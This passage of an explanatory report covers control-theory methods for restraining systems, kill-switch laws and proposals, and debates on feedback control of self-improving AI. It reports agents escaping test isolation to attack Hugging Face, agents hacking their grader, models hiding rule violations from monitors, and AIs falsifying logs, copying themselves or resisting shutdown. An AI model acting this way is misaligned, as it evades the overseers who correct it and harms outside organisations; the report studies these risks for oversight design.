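If the untrusted controller's command is within the limit, the system applies it unchanged. Otherwise, the system applies the nearest permitted command. With several controls and limits, a computer finds that command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

With the car starting from rest as before, the barrier function begins to reduce the acceleration after 0.91 seconds, whereas Simplex does nothing for 1.3 seconds. A designer can delay the barrier function's intervention by letting the margin shrink faster, but the correction is then more abrupt.

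Researchers disagree about how smooth these corrections are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say the method eliminates the abrupt switching of Simplex. Jäger and colleagues expect small fluctuations near the boundary to turn the limit on and off, which is partly why they chose Simplex. The car's correction varies smoothly with its state, but noisy sensors or conflicting limits could make it less smooth. Conflicting limits might even leave the optimisation with no solution, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case.

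### Robots that slow down near people

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. Many slow down as a person approaches and stop at a minimum distance, a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. This distance must let the robot stop before the person reaches it, so it is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot is stopping, how far the robot moves in that time, and a margin for sensor error.

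Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machine safety. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the margin is 0.2 metres.

| Speed of the robot | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.85 m |
| Close to zero | 0.52 m |

A robot that could only run at full speed or stop would have to stop whenever someone came within 2.2 metres. With graded speeds, it can keep working at half speed while someone stands 1.3 metres away. It has to stop only when the person is about half a metre away, and it can resume when they step back.

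The distances depend on the assumed walking speed. If someone runs at the robot at 3 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.9 metres instead of 1.2. An emergency stop button is a separate backup, but nobody can press it in the fraction of a second available.

### When switching causes instability

Alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y. Each second, controller A halves both, but as a side effect it also adds twice the old value of y to x. Controller B halves both and adds twice the old value of x to y. If both errors start at 1, the larger of the two develops like this:

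| Time | One controller throughout | Alternating every second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 seconds | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 seconds | 1.6 | 11 |
| 4 seconds | 1.1 | 24 |
| 5 seconds | 0.7 | 50 |
| 6 seconds | 0.4 | 106 |

When A runs alone, x rises at first but then fades, because y is shrinking and adds less to x each time. When the controllers alternate, B takes over just after A has made x large and adds twice that value to y. A then adds twice the enlarged y to x.

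The remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, which is how long a controller must stay active before another may replace it. In this example, four seconds is slightly too short, so the errors still grow. With five seconds, they shrink by about 60% in every ten-second cycle.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use a general formula for the time required. Each controller has its own measure of the total error, which shrinks at a rate of at least γ while that controller is in charge. The measures weigh the errors differently, so a switch can raise the total by a factor of up to ν. If the controllers switch every T seconds, each interval multiplies the total by at most νe^(−γT). This is below 1 if

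T > ln ν / γ

If a switch can quadruple the total and γ is 1 per second, the dwell time must exceed 1.4 seconds. Meeting this condition guarantees stability, but a system may remain stable with somewhat faster switching. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, the formula gave a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds, but the system became unstable only at about 1.2 seconds.

Eslami and Yu's paper is about AI agents that choose between controllers and adjust them during operation. The adjustments and any delay reduce the effective γ, and halving it doubles the dwell time. An agent that always picks the controller that looks best at the moment can therefore destabilise a system that each controller alone could have stabilised. Eslami and Yu prove this formula under assumptions that they admit are hard to check for large language models, and their simulations use systems with only a few variables.

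A minimum dwell time can conflict with the safety layer. The car in the braking example can't wait another 1.4 seconds before it brakes. The trusted controller has to take over immediately, so any waiting has to come before control returns to the untrusted one.

Without such a wait, the car's trusted controller would hand back control 8 centimetres from the wall, at 0.2 m/s, and would have to brake again a tenth of a second later. The decision rule would still prevent a crash, but the car would jerk. The F-16 system avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Jäger and colleagues use hysteresis, returning control only when the robot is well inside the small stable region. During a recovery, their robot may switch to another trusted controller only if it recovers faster, which limits the number of switches.

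### Graded restrictions for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending emails or moving money. Such agents have no stopping-distance formula, so the proposals mostly rely on tests and statistical warning signs. They restrict the agent in steps because stopping can also cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that unnecessary restriction can make a robot freeze in the middle of a task. This is unsafe if, for example, the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

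*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes restricting an agent quickly and restoring its freedom slowly. An agent might start by acting alone. After one failed check, it would immediately need a human to confirm each action, and after another, it would have to wait for a human to authorise the action. It would regain one level only after its pass rate had stayed above a threshold for a set number of checks. The threshold for restoring freedom is higher than the one for removing it, so this design also uses hysteresis.

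The asymmetry makes sense if a missed danger does much more harm than a delay, but it also increases the effect of false alarms. If an agent does nothing wrong but 1% of its checks fail by mistake, a system with two levels and a requirement of 100 passes in a row would keep it at the stricter level 63% of the time. Requiring only 20 passes would reduce that to 18%. An attacker who can fake passes can also get restrictions loosened for an agent that hasn't earned it. The proposal is a working draft for internet engineers that leaves the thresholds to whoever runs the agent and reports no tests.

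*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes RiskGate, which tracks how far an agent's recent behaviour has moved from its normal pattern and tightens the thresholds for blocking actions when the trend looks bad. If the thresholds are already as tight as possible and the agent is at the edge of its permitted range, RiskGate stops the agent. Only a human operator can loosen the thresholds, so that an attacker can't trick the system into doing so.

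Marín and Chaudhary prove that RiskGate always has a permitted action available. They call the theorem "deliberately weak", because stopping is always permitted and a stopped agent counts as a success. The theorem doesn't show that tightening would keep a working agent safe. They have published software and worked examples but left performance measurements for later.

RiskGate estimates the time left before a violation by extending the recent trend in a straight line. Suppose a deviation is at 40% of its limit and doubles every 10 minutes. At its current rate, it would reach the limit in 22 minutes, but because it is accelerating, it gets there in 13. The software warns when the trend is curved and also checks each limit separately. The estimate still tends to be too long, so a warning based on it can come too late, although the paper calls it conservative. Marín and Chaudhary also say they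 would rather overestimate risk, but the component that tunes the thresholds penalizes a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

Ramaswamy and Wang's *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (2026) defines five levels of permission, called gears, for software agents and robots, including observing, suggesting, planning and executing. A fault can move an agent to a more restricted gear. Under stated assumptions about the robots and their faults, Ramaswamy and Wang prove several safety properties, including that robots in a team never collide.

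They also simulated three robot arms on an assembly task 10,000 times, with fault sizes based on measurements of real arms. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a baseline that treated each robot separately. Because this baseline missed almost every anomaly, a comparison with a good conventional fault detector would be more informative. The simulated faults were errors in an arm's position, so the result is evidence about robots but provides little evidence about whether the gears would restrain a software agent.

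## Throttling and stopping AI systems in law and practice

A company could apply graded restrictions like these to its own AI agents. Some lawmakers want governments to be able to restrict or stop AI systems too, usually with what they call a "kill switch". Current proposals range from suspending one user's account to shutting down a model everywhere, although the name suggests an all-or-nothing action.

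### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running, according to Perez. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and it has not become law. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to:

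- stop a system's *inference*, which means running it to produce output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

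- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of damage
- the system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

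These triggers differ in how early they would allow a stop. A shutdown after ten deaths can only limit further harm, whereas concealment could be an early warning. The last trigger is so broad that it might cover ordinary malfunctions, such as a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. In practice, the Secretary would have a lot of discretion over where to set the trip threshold.

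The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. If an agent were breaking into computers and the number affected doubled every day, the total would grow about 33,000-fold in that time. The Secretary could act sooner on information from other sources, but the reporting rule alone provides oversight after the event and is too slow to support an emergency stop.

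Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, notify users and preserve the system's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Government inspectors would check that it had complied. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

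The bill is weaker on throttling than its sponsors suggest. A press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill text that Lieu posted includes throttling in a list of graded measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Throttling is not one of the four required capabilities. If the rules left it out, the Secretary might order a company to slow a model down when the company had no means of doing so. A hospital that depends on the model would probably prefer a slow service to none, and the bill does require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

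### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. His executive order of 18 September 2026 directed two state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order did not itself require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

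The recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes proposals that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summary does not define an emergency or specify when a model could restart. The state would gain this power only if the legislature passed a law.

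California's existing law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither this law nor a similar one in New York gives anyone the power to interrupt a model.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending. The supplier has to build in a way to stop the system, and the organisation using the system appoints the people who can stop it.

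Perez notes that public authorities cannot press the stop button themselves. They can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

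The Act does not define a safe state. For a hiring system this may not matter much, since staff can read the applications themselves. A safe state is harder to define for an agent that is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database.

A 2013 rail disaster in Quebec shows why it matters what state a system is left in after a stop. An oil train was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The pressure leaked away, and too few hand brakes had been applied to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators then issued new rules for securing parked trains. Perez finds no AI law that specifies what a safe halt requires.

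### Who can order a stop

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. South Korea and Vietnam give public authorities some of the most direct powers.

| Law or proposal | Who can order a stop | What they can order | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A proportionate response, up to full shutdown | After one of the listed incidents |
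| California's recommendations (proposed) | The state | Immediate shutdown | In an emergency |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | A halt in a safe state | When that person judges it necessary |
| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | Temporary suspension or recall | After a serious incident, when necessary |

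South Korean officials could use their power before anyone is hurt, but so many of them hold it that it may be unclear who should act. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so ministers had no AI-specific law under which to order a stop.

None of the 40 documents fully explains when a stopped system may restart. The PAUSE Act, a California chatbot bill that did not become law, came closer. If a user twice expressed a serious personal crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

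### What was missing in past incidents

Giving officials more power to stop AI systems helps only if a lack of power is what prevents them from doing so. Perez examined this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions about whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered these questions for the other 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers.

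Perez settled disagreements using rules written after previewing 200 incidents but before settling the full set. Perez also personally decided disputed cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm.

After Perez removed cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 incidents remained. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count that as a stop because the harm had already happened.

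Of the 241 systems that stopped, only 32 had a built-in technical cutoff that worked in real time. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest. An AI system may resist an attempt to stop it, but Perez found only two such incidents.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez sorted these into cases that lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system and cases that lacked the technology:

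| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Some US courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It would have been easy to switch off, but no institution existed with the authority to review and withdraw it. The mall robot, by contrast, lacked the technology to recognise the danger in time.

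For systems that act with little supervision, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the authority to do so in only five. This suggests that a new legal power would do little unless companies also built the means to stop these systems. However, 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which are the main concern of the current proposals.

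### How far to trust the incident study

The two AI systems agreed in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system involved, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Some agreement was likely by chance, because most incidents had no stop. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second.

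Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both systems agreed and changed the answer in five. Two language models may misread a news report in the same way, just as two sensors of the same type can fail together.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez has no measure of agreement for it. The results also depend on how the study classifies deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads on online platforms. Perez counted these as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for them isn't technically feasible either. Someone who gave more weight to that problem would classify many of them as cases of missing technology.

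The database also under-reports successful stops, since prevented incidents rarely make the news. The 80% figure therefore describes publicly reported incidents and can't be read as the failure rate for AI systems in general. The finding that every incident could in principle have been stopped is weaker than it sounds, because it includes stops that would have required technology nobody had yet developed.

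### Narrow and broad stops

An AI agent usually consists of a model, a program that connects the model to tools such as email, and the computers that run both. Different companies may control each part. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that a stop can act at many levels and be narrow or broad at each. The table combines their examples with measures from the House bill and from Perez:

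| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Copies running elsewhere |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Activity through other connections |
| Accounts | Suspend one user | End everyone's access to the model | Instructions the model has already issued |
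| Agent | Block one tool | Shut down the program that runs the agent | The model, which other programs can still use |

None of these ways to stop an agent undoes what it has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. Disconnecting Knight Capital's program would likewise not have reversed its trades.

A broader stop is more likely to catch everything, but it also affects more people who have done nothing wrong. If one customer is using a model for fraud, suspending that account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that officials may need to combine several broader stops.

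Before ordering a stop, officials have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it has worked. Companies and governments could reduce the delay this adds by agreeing in advance whom to contact and testing the procedure. Microsoft's 2022 standard for responsible AI includes a useful step, documenting how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere.

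Regulators and companies also restrict systems without stopping them. In 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI continued developing the model but moved it to isolated test environments, limited its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

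### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

In June 2026, a US government order led to a much broader stop than it required. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

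Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality and cut off only those the order covered, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. A narrower shutdown would have required checking every user's nationality, and a company can't prepare a separate switch for every order a government might give.

The order relied on export controls because the US had no law specifically for stopping AI systems. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the order, since a safeguard bypass is not by itself one of the incidents the bill lists. That may be a strength or a weakness of the bill, depending on how dangerous the bypass was, and the government published no specific finding on that.

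Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter to block the bypass. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The stop took effect within hours on disputed evidence, but restarting required a specific repair. This stricter condition for restarting resembles hysteresis. However, blocking one known bypass does not rule out others.

Aviation regulators have a more developed procedure for returning a system to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez argues that AI regulation needs a similar sequence of investigation, repair, testing and conditional return.

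### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and agents reached the open internet. About 700 took part in an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the attackers from its own systems, but it had no control over the computers running them. OpenAI had that control, but a kill switch there could not have helped until someone knew that its agents were responsible.

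Better monitoring at OpenAI might therefore have shortened the delay more than a faster switch would have. The same was true of the escalator at Davis station, near Boston, where nearly all of the delay came before anyone pressed the button. Letting victims alert every major AI developer at once might also help, because each developer could then check whether its own agents were involved.

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It is unclear whether the bill would cover such a case, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the agents were part of a test but had left its intended environment. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment would make this clear.

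### Cutting the power

Cutting off the electricity is a possible last resort for stopping an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do so fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, which takes time.

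Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last and least precise of several options. A developer or cloud provider can first revoke the agent's passwords and network access. The developer can then shut down the model, or the data centre's operator can shut down the computers. If neither does, the authorities could try to force network companies to disconnect the site, but they would have to reach every company that connects it to the internet, and their legal powers to compel those companies are weak or untested.

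In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, modifies it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The model's developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no control over the modified agent or the computers running it. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, so the firm doesn't act.

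The AI Kill Switch Act might not help here. The firm would probably earn far less than $500 million a year from the system, so the bill would not cover it unless the Secretary broadened the definition. The developer might be large enough, but it could not carry out an order to stop the agent. An order to the data centre would be more useful, but Perez notes that the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply.

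Even a lawful power cut might not shut down a data centre immediately, because data centres have backup power for when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. To complete the shutdown, someone would have to switch off the backup power on site or wait for it to run out.

Officials also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so an agent could be running at any of many smaller, less visible sites. If it can move to new computers faster than officials can detect it and order a power cut, cutting the power at the old site is unlikely to stop it. Colgan and colleagues therefore see a power cut as most useful against a moderately dangerous system that is running on identifiable hardware and can't quickly move.

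## Whether the control-theory analogies hold for AI

Advocates of an AI kill switch compare it to an emergency button, a reactor scram or a trading halt. Other writers compare AI to a rocket or a thermostat and conclude that it needs constant correction. These analogies can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest a quantity to measure, such as the growth rate multiplied by the delay. But only evidence from AI itself can establish the value of that quantity for an AI system, or whether AI resembles the system it is compared to in the ways that matter.

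### The case for feedback

Beren Millidge (2025) argues for feedback in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build better ones still. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

Millidge imagines a world without feedback control, where engineers try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and uneven thrust push it off course, and some scientists conclude that nobody will ever reach another planet. Real spacecraft measure their course and correct it on the way. Millidge thinks much of the pessimism about AI comes from a similar oversight. It assumes that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts improving itself, and can then only hope that the values survive.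 The argument runs as follows:

1. Without correction, small errors in an AI's values will grow as it improves itself.
2. Nobody can make the starting values accurate enough to prevent this.
3. Feedback can keep errors small without an exact model of the system, and a simple controller can steer a complex system, as a thermostat does.
4. During self-improvement, developers can measure how far the values have drifted and push them back.
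5. Feedback could therefore keep a self-improving AI aligned.

The rocket example shows that a target can be reachable even when small starting errors matter a great deal. It doesn't support step 4. Millidge lists the sensors, the means of correction, the target and the delay as open questions. One reader replied that these are the hard part, because nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, and called control theory "a framework at best". That seems fair, though a framework is useful if it helps researchers decide what to measure.

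Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Most safety tests provide evidence about one model under particular conditions, whereas researchers can use control theory to prove that a system will stay within limits, if the equations describing it are right. Perrier also divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to law and society, to help researchers see how controls at different layers interact. For example, badly chosen training data could undermine a good filter on the model's output.

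An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the feedback argument to companies that run AI agents. It argues that if a control program has to approve every step, the delays add up and staff start to bypass it. The article recommends monitoring agents constantly but letting routine steps go ahead without approval. If an agent's behaviour drifts, the control program takes away some of its tools, narrows the data it can reach or sends its work to a person. Irreversible actions still need approval in advance, since feedback would come too late. The article also claims, without giving measurements, that the overhead of approving every step grows exponentially. By a simple estimate, the delay grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If each check takes two seconds, 300 steps take an extra ten minutes.

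### Measuring alignment

Cruise control is simple because a speedometer measures the quantity that matters. To measure alignment, Millidge suggests behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. In theory, developers can observe almost everything, since they can inspect every weight and internal signal, but they can't yet read a model's goals from its weights. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why some systems are hard to shut down, adds that watching a program's behaviour can't provide a general guarantee unless someone also understands how the program works.

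Perrier's mathematical example shows how much a measurement can miss. In simplified form, the model's weights change at each training step:

new weights = old weights − correction + random noise

The controller receives only a score, such as a toxicity rating, which is a fixed linear combination of the weights plus measurement noise. Perrier says the controller and the method for estimating the weights are jointly optimal despite this limit. This claim fails if there is more than one weight and noise affects them all. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. If noise raises one by 5 and lowers the other by 5, the score stays the same and the controller does nothing. Over time, random changes like this can move the weights arbitrarily far apart while the score stays on target.

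A real developer would use many tests instead of one score, but would still miss any drift that none of them could detect. Perrier's example also leaves out the compounding growth that makes self-improvement worrying. Its errors accumulate from noise instead of causing further errors, so the example has no growth rate.

Setting a target is also harder for an AI than for cruise control, where the driver chooses a speed. People disagree about what values an AI should have, and one of Millidge's readers called the target "very vague". Feedback suits narrow targets better, such as keeping an agent from deleting files outside its project.

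### Pushing in the right direction

Millidge says that a controller can work without an exact estimate of how strong its corrections are, but it must have their direction right. If a dial marked "go left" turns the vehicle right, feedback makes the error worse. In the equation for a simple feedback loop, the deviation x would change at the rate (a + k)x instead of (a − k)x, so a stronger correction k would make the deviation grow faster.

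Developers can retrain a model, edit its weights or adjust its internal signals to strengthen or weaken a concept. These methods can change the measurement without changing the behaviour behind it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks and a monitor catches four-fifths of the violations, so the measured rate is 8%. The developer retrains the model until the measured rate is 1%. That result fits several outcomes:

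| Effect of the retraining | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| All violations became equally rarer | 1% | 1.25% |
| Only violations that the monitor catches became rarer | 1% | 3% |
| The model learned to hide most of its violations | 1% | 10% |

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Perrier replies that the law affects every method that optimises something, and that robust control theory has tools for uncertain measurements. But those tools generally need a limit on how wrong the measurement can be, and in the last row of the table the correction itself makes the measurement worse. Developers could keep a second test that they never use in training. It would serve the same purpose as a separate high-level switch on a petrol tank, provided the model can't exploit the same flaw in both tests.

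Another reader argued that developers who could measure alignment reliably would not need control theory, because they could adjust the weights until the measurement was right. But repeatedly measuring and adjusting is feedback. The objection is strongest as an argument for improving measurement first, since better control methods achieve little until then.

### Delay and pauses between rounds

A spacecraft is an easy system to correct because its course error grows slowly. If it leaves Earth a thousandth of a degree off course, it will be about 8,700 km off after travelling 500 million km, which is more than the width of Mars. If gravity is ignored, the error grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so the error after 100 days takes another 100 days to double. Navigators can therefore spend days measuring the course before they correct it.

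If errors in an AI's values produce further errors, they could grow exponentially instead. Simple proportional feedback can then work only if the errors take longer than about 0.7 times the delay to double. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that OpenAI trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the delay was three months, proportional feedback could have worked only on errors that took more than two months to double. Meeting Casella's stricter limit would have required a doubling time of more than 13 months. Neither Millidge nor Perrier estimates how fast misalignment would grow.

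Millidge's main reply is that developers can pause the AI after each round of self-improvement for as long as their tests take. Even without a pause, Millidge expects rounds that involve retraining to take weeks or months, which would leave time for people to take part.

Pausing is a real advantage over flying an unstable aircraft, because a stored model does not drift while engineers examine it. If everything stops, the length of the delay no longer matters, but the size of each round does. Suppose testing and correction leave a deviation of at most r. The next round multiplies it by g and adds a new error n. The developers can still recover if

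gr + n < L

where L is the largest deviation they can correct. If r is 2, g is 5 and L is 50, they can cope with new errors of up to 40. If one round introduces an error of 60, the pause comes too late, however long it lasts. Smaller rounds would help if the new error builds up gradually.

Changes in a model's behavior may not build up gradually. A reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that self-improvement happens in finite steps, that small changes to a model could have large effects, and that crossing a threshold in ability could make earlier trends misleading. Developers could get some evidence about this by measuring how much models change between rounds of self-improvement while the models are still too weak to do serious harm. Millidge also recommends testing feedback methods on weaker systems first.

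### Starting close to the target

For an unstable system, feedback that can saturate works only within a region around the target. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may be aligned well enough to start inside that region. Near the target, a rough model of the system is accurate enough for good control, which keeps the system near the target.

For AI, nobody knows where the region ends. One reader also thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists as claiming that a nearly aligned AI will drift away. In this reader's account, they claim that the AI has the wrong goals from the start and cooperates only because it is too weak to do better by resisting. Its behaviour would be close to the target even though its goals were far from it, and its behaviour might change abruptly once the AI became capable enough. Until then, feedback based on behaviour would have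 nothing to correct.

The reader doesn't accept the pessimists' view and thinks there is about a 67% chance that future AI systems will keep doing what they say they will do. To find out which account is right, researchers need to know whether a model's good behaviour depends on its weakness. Ordinary tests can't show this if the model behaves well only because it expects to be caught.

### When the system works against its controller

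Unlike a rocket, an AI system might try to mislead the people steering it. FAI's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026) notes that early researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, were already asking how to steer something that reacts to being steered.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay based on a book of the same name by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, breaks a controller's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A capable AI could interfere with each of these. It could falsify the logs its operator reads, copy itself to computers nobody monitors, or influence regulators through lobbying or propaganda. The essay concludes that controlling such a system is partly a security problem.

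In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a real attempt to interfere with a sensor: the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but says that similar, less severe incidents have occurred at Anthropic. A controller designed for random noise has no protection against such interference, because the false readings are the ones most likely to prevent a correction.

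Millidge answers that a mostly aligned AI would want to stay aligned, and so would accept a pause or at least not fight it. This is plausible, but cooperation then depends on the AI starting with goals close to the intended ones. If its starting goals are wrong, the AI may also corrupt the measurements that would have revealed this. Several of the conditions that feedback needs can therefore fail together, just as sensors that share a power supply can.

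Perrier would model the AI as a player in a game, with its own objective, and look for controls that work even against a hostile player. This describes the problem better than modeling the AI as random noise. But Perrier acknowledges that the equations may be too hard to solve for real systems, and someone would still have to specify the AI's objective and capabilities.

### Feedback inside the AI

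Gordon Worley warns in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* that feedback also lets an AI optimise. In an *open-loop* system, inputs do not depend on outputs. An open-loop paperclip machine keeps following its instructions, even if it is making fewer paperclips than it could. A *closed-loop* machine can observe its results and change its behaviour to make more. Because an open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, a person has an opportunity to intervene.

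Worley suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train others, and guesses, without giving a calculation, that this might make people 20% safer. Worley lists several problems with the idea. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and a language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour by using its memory. A dangerous closed-loop AI might appear to be open-loop until it was too late to control it.

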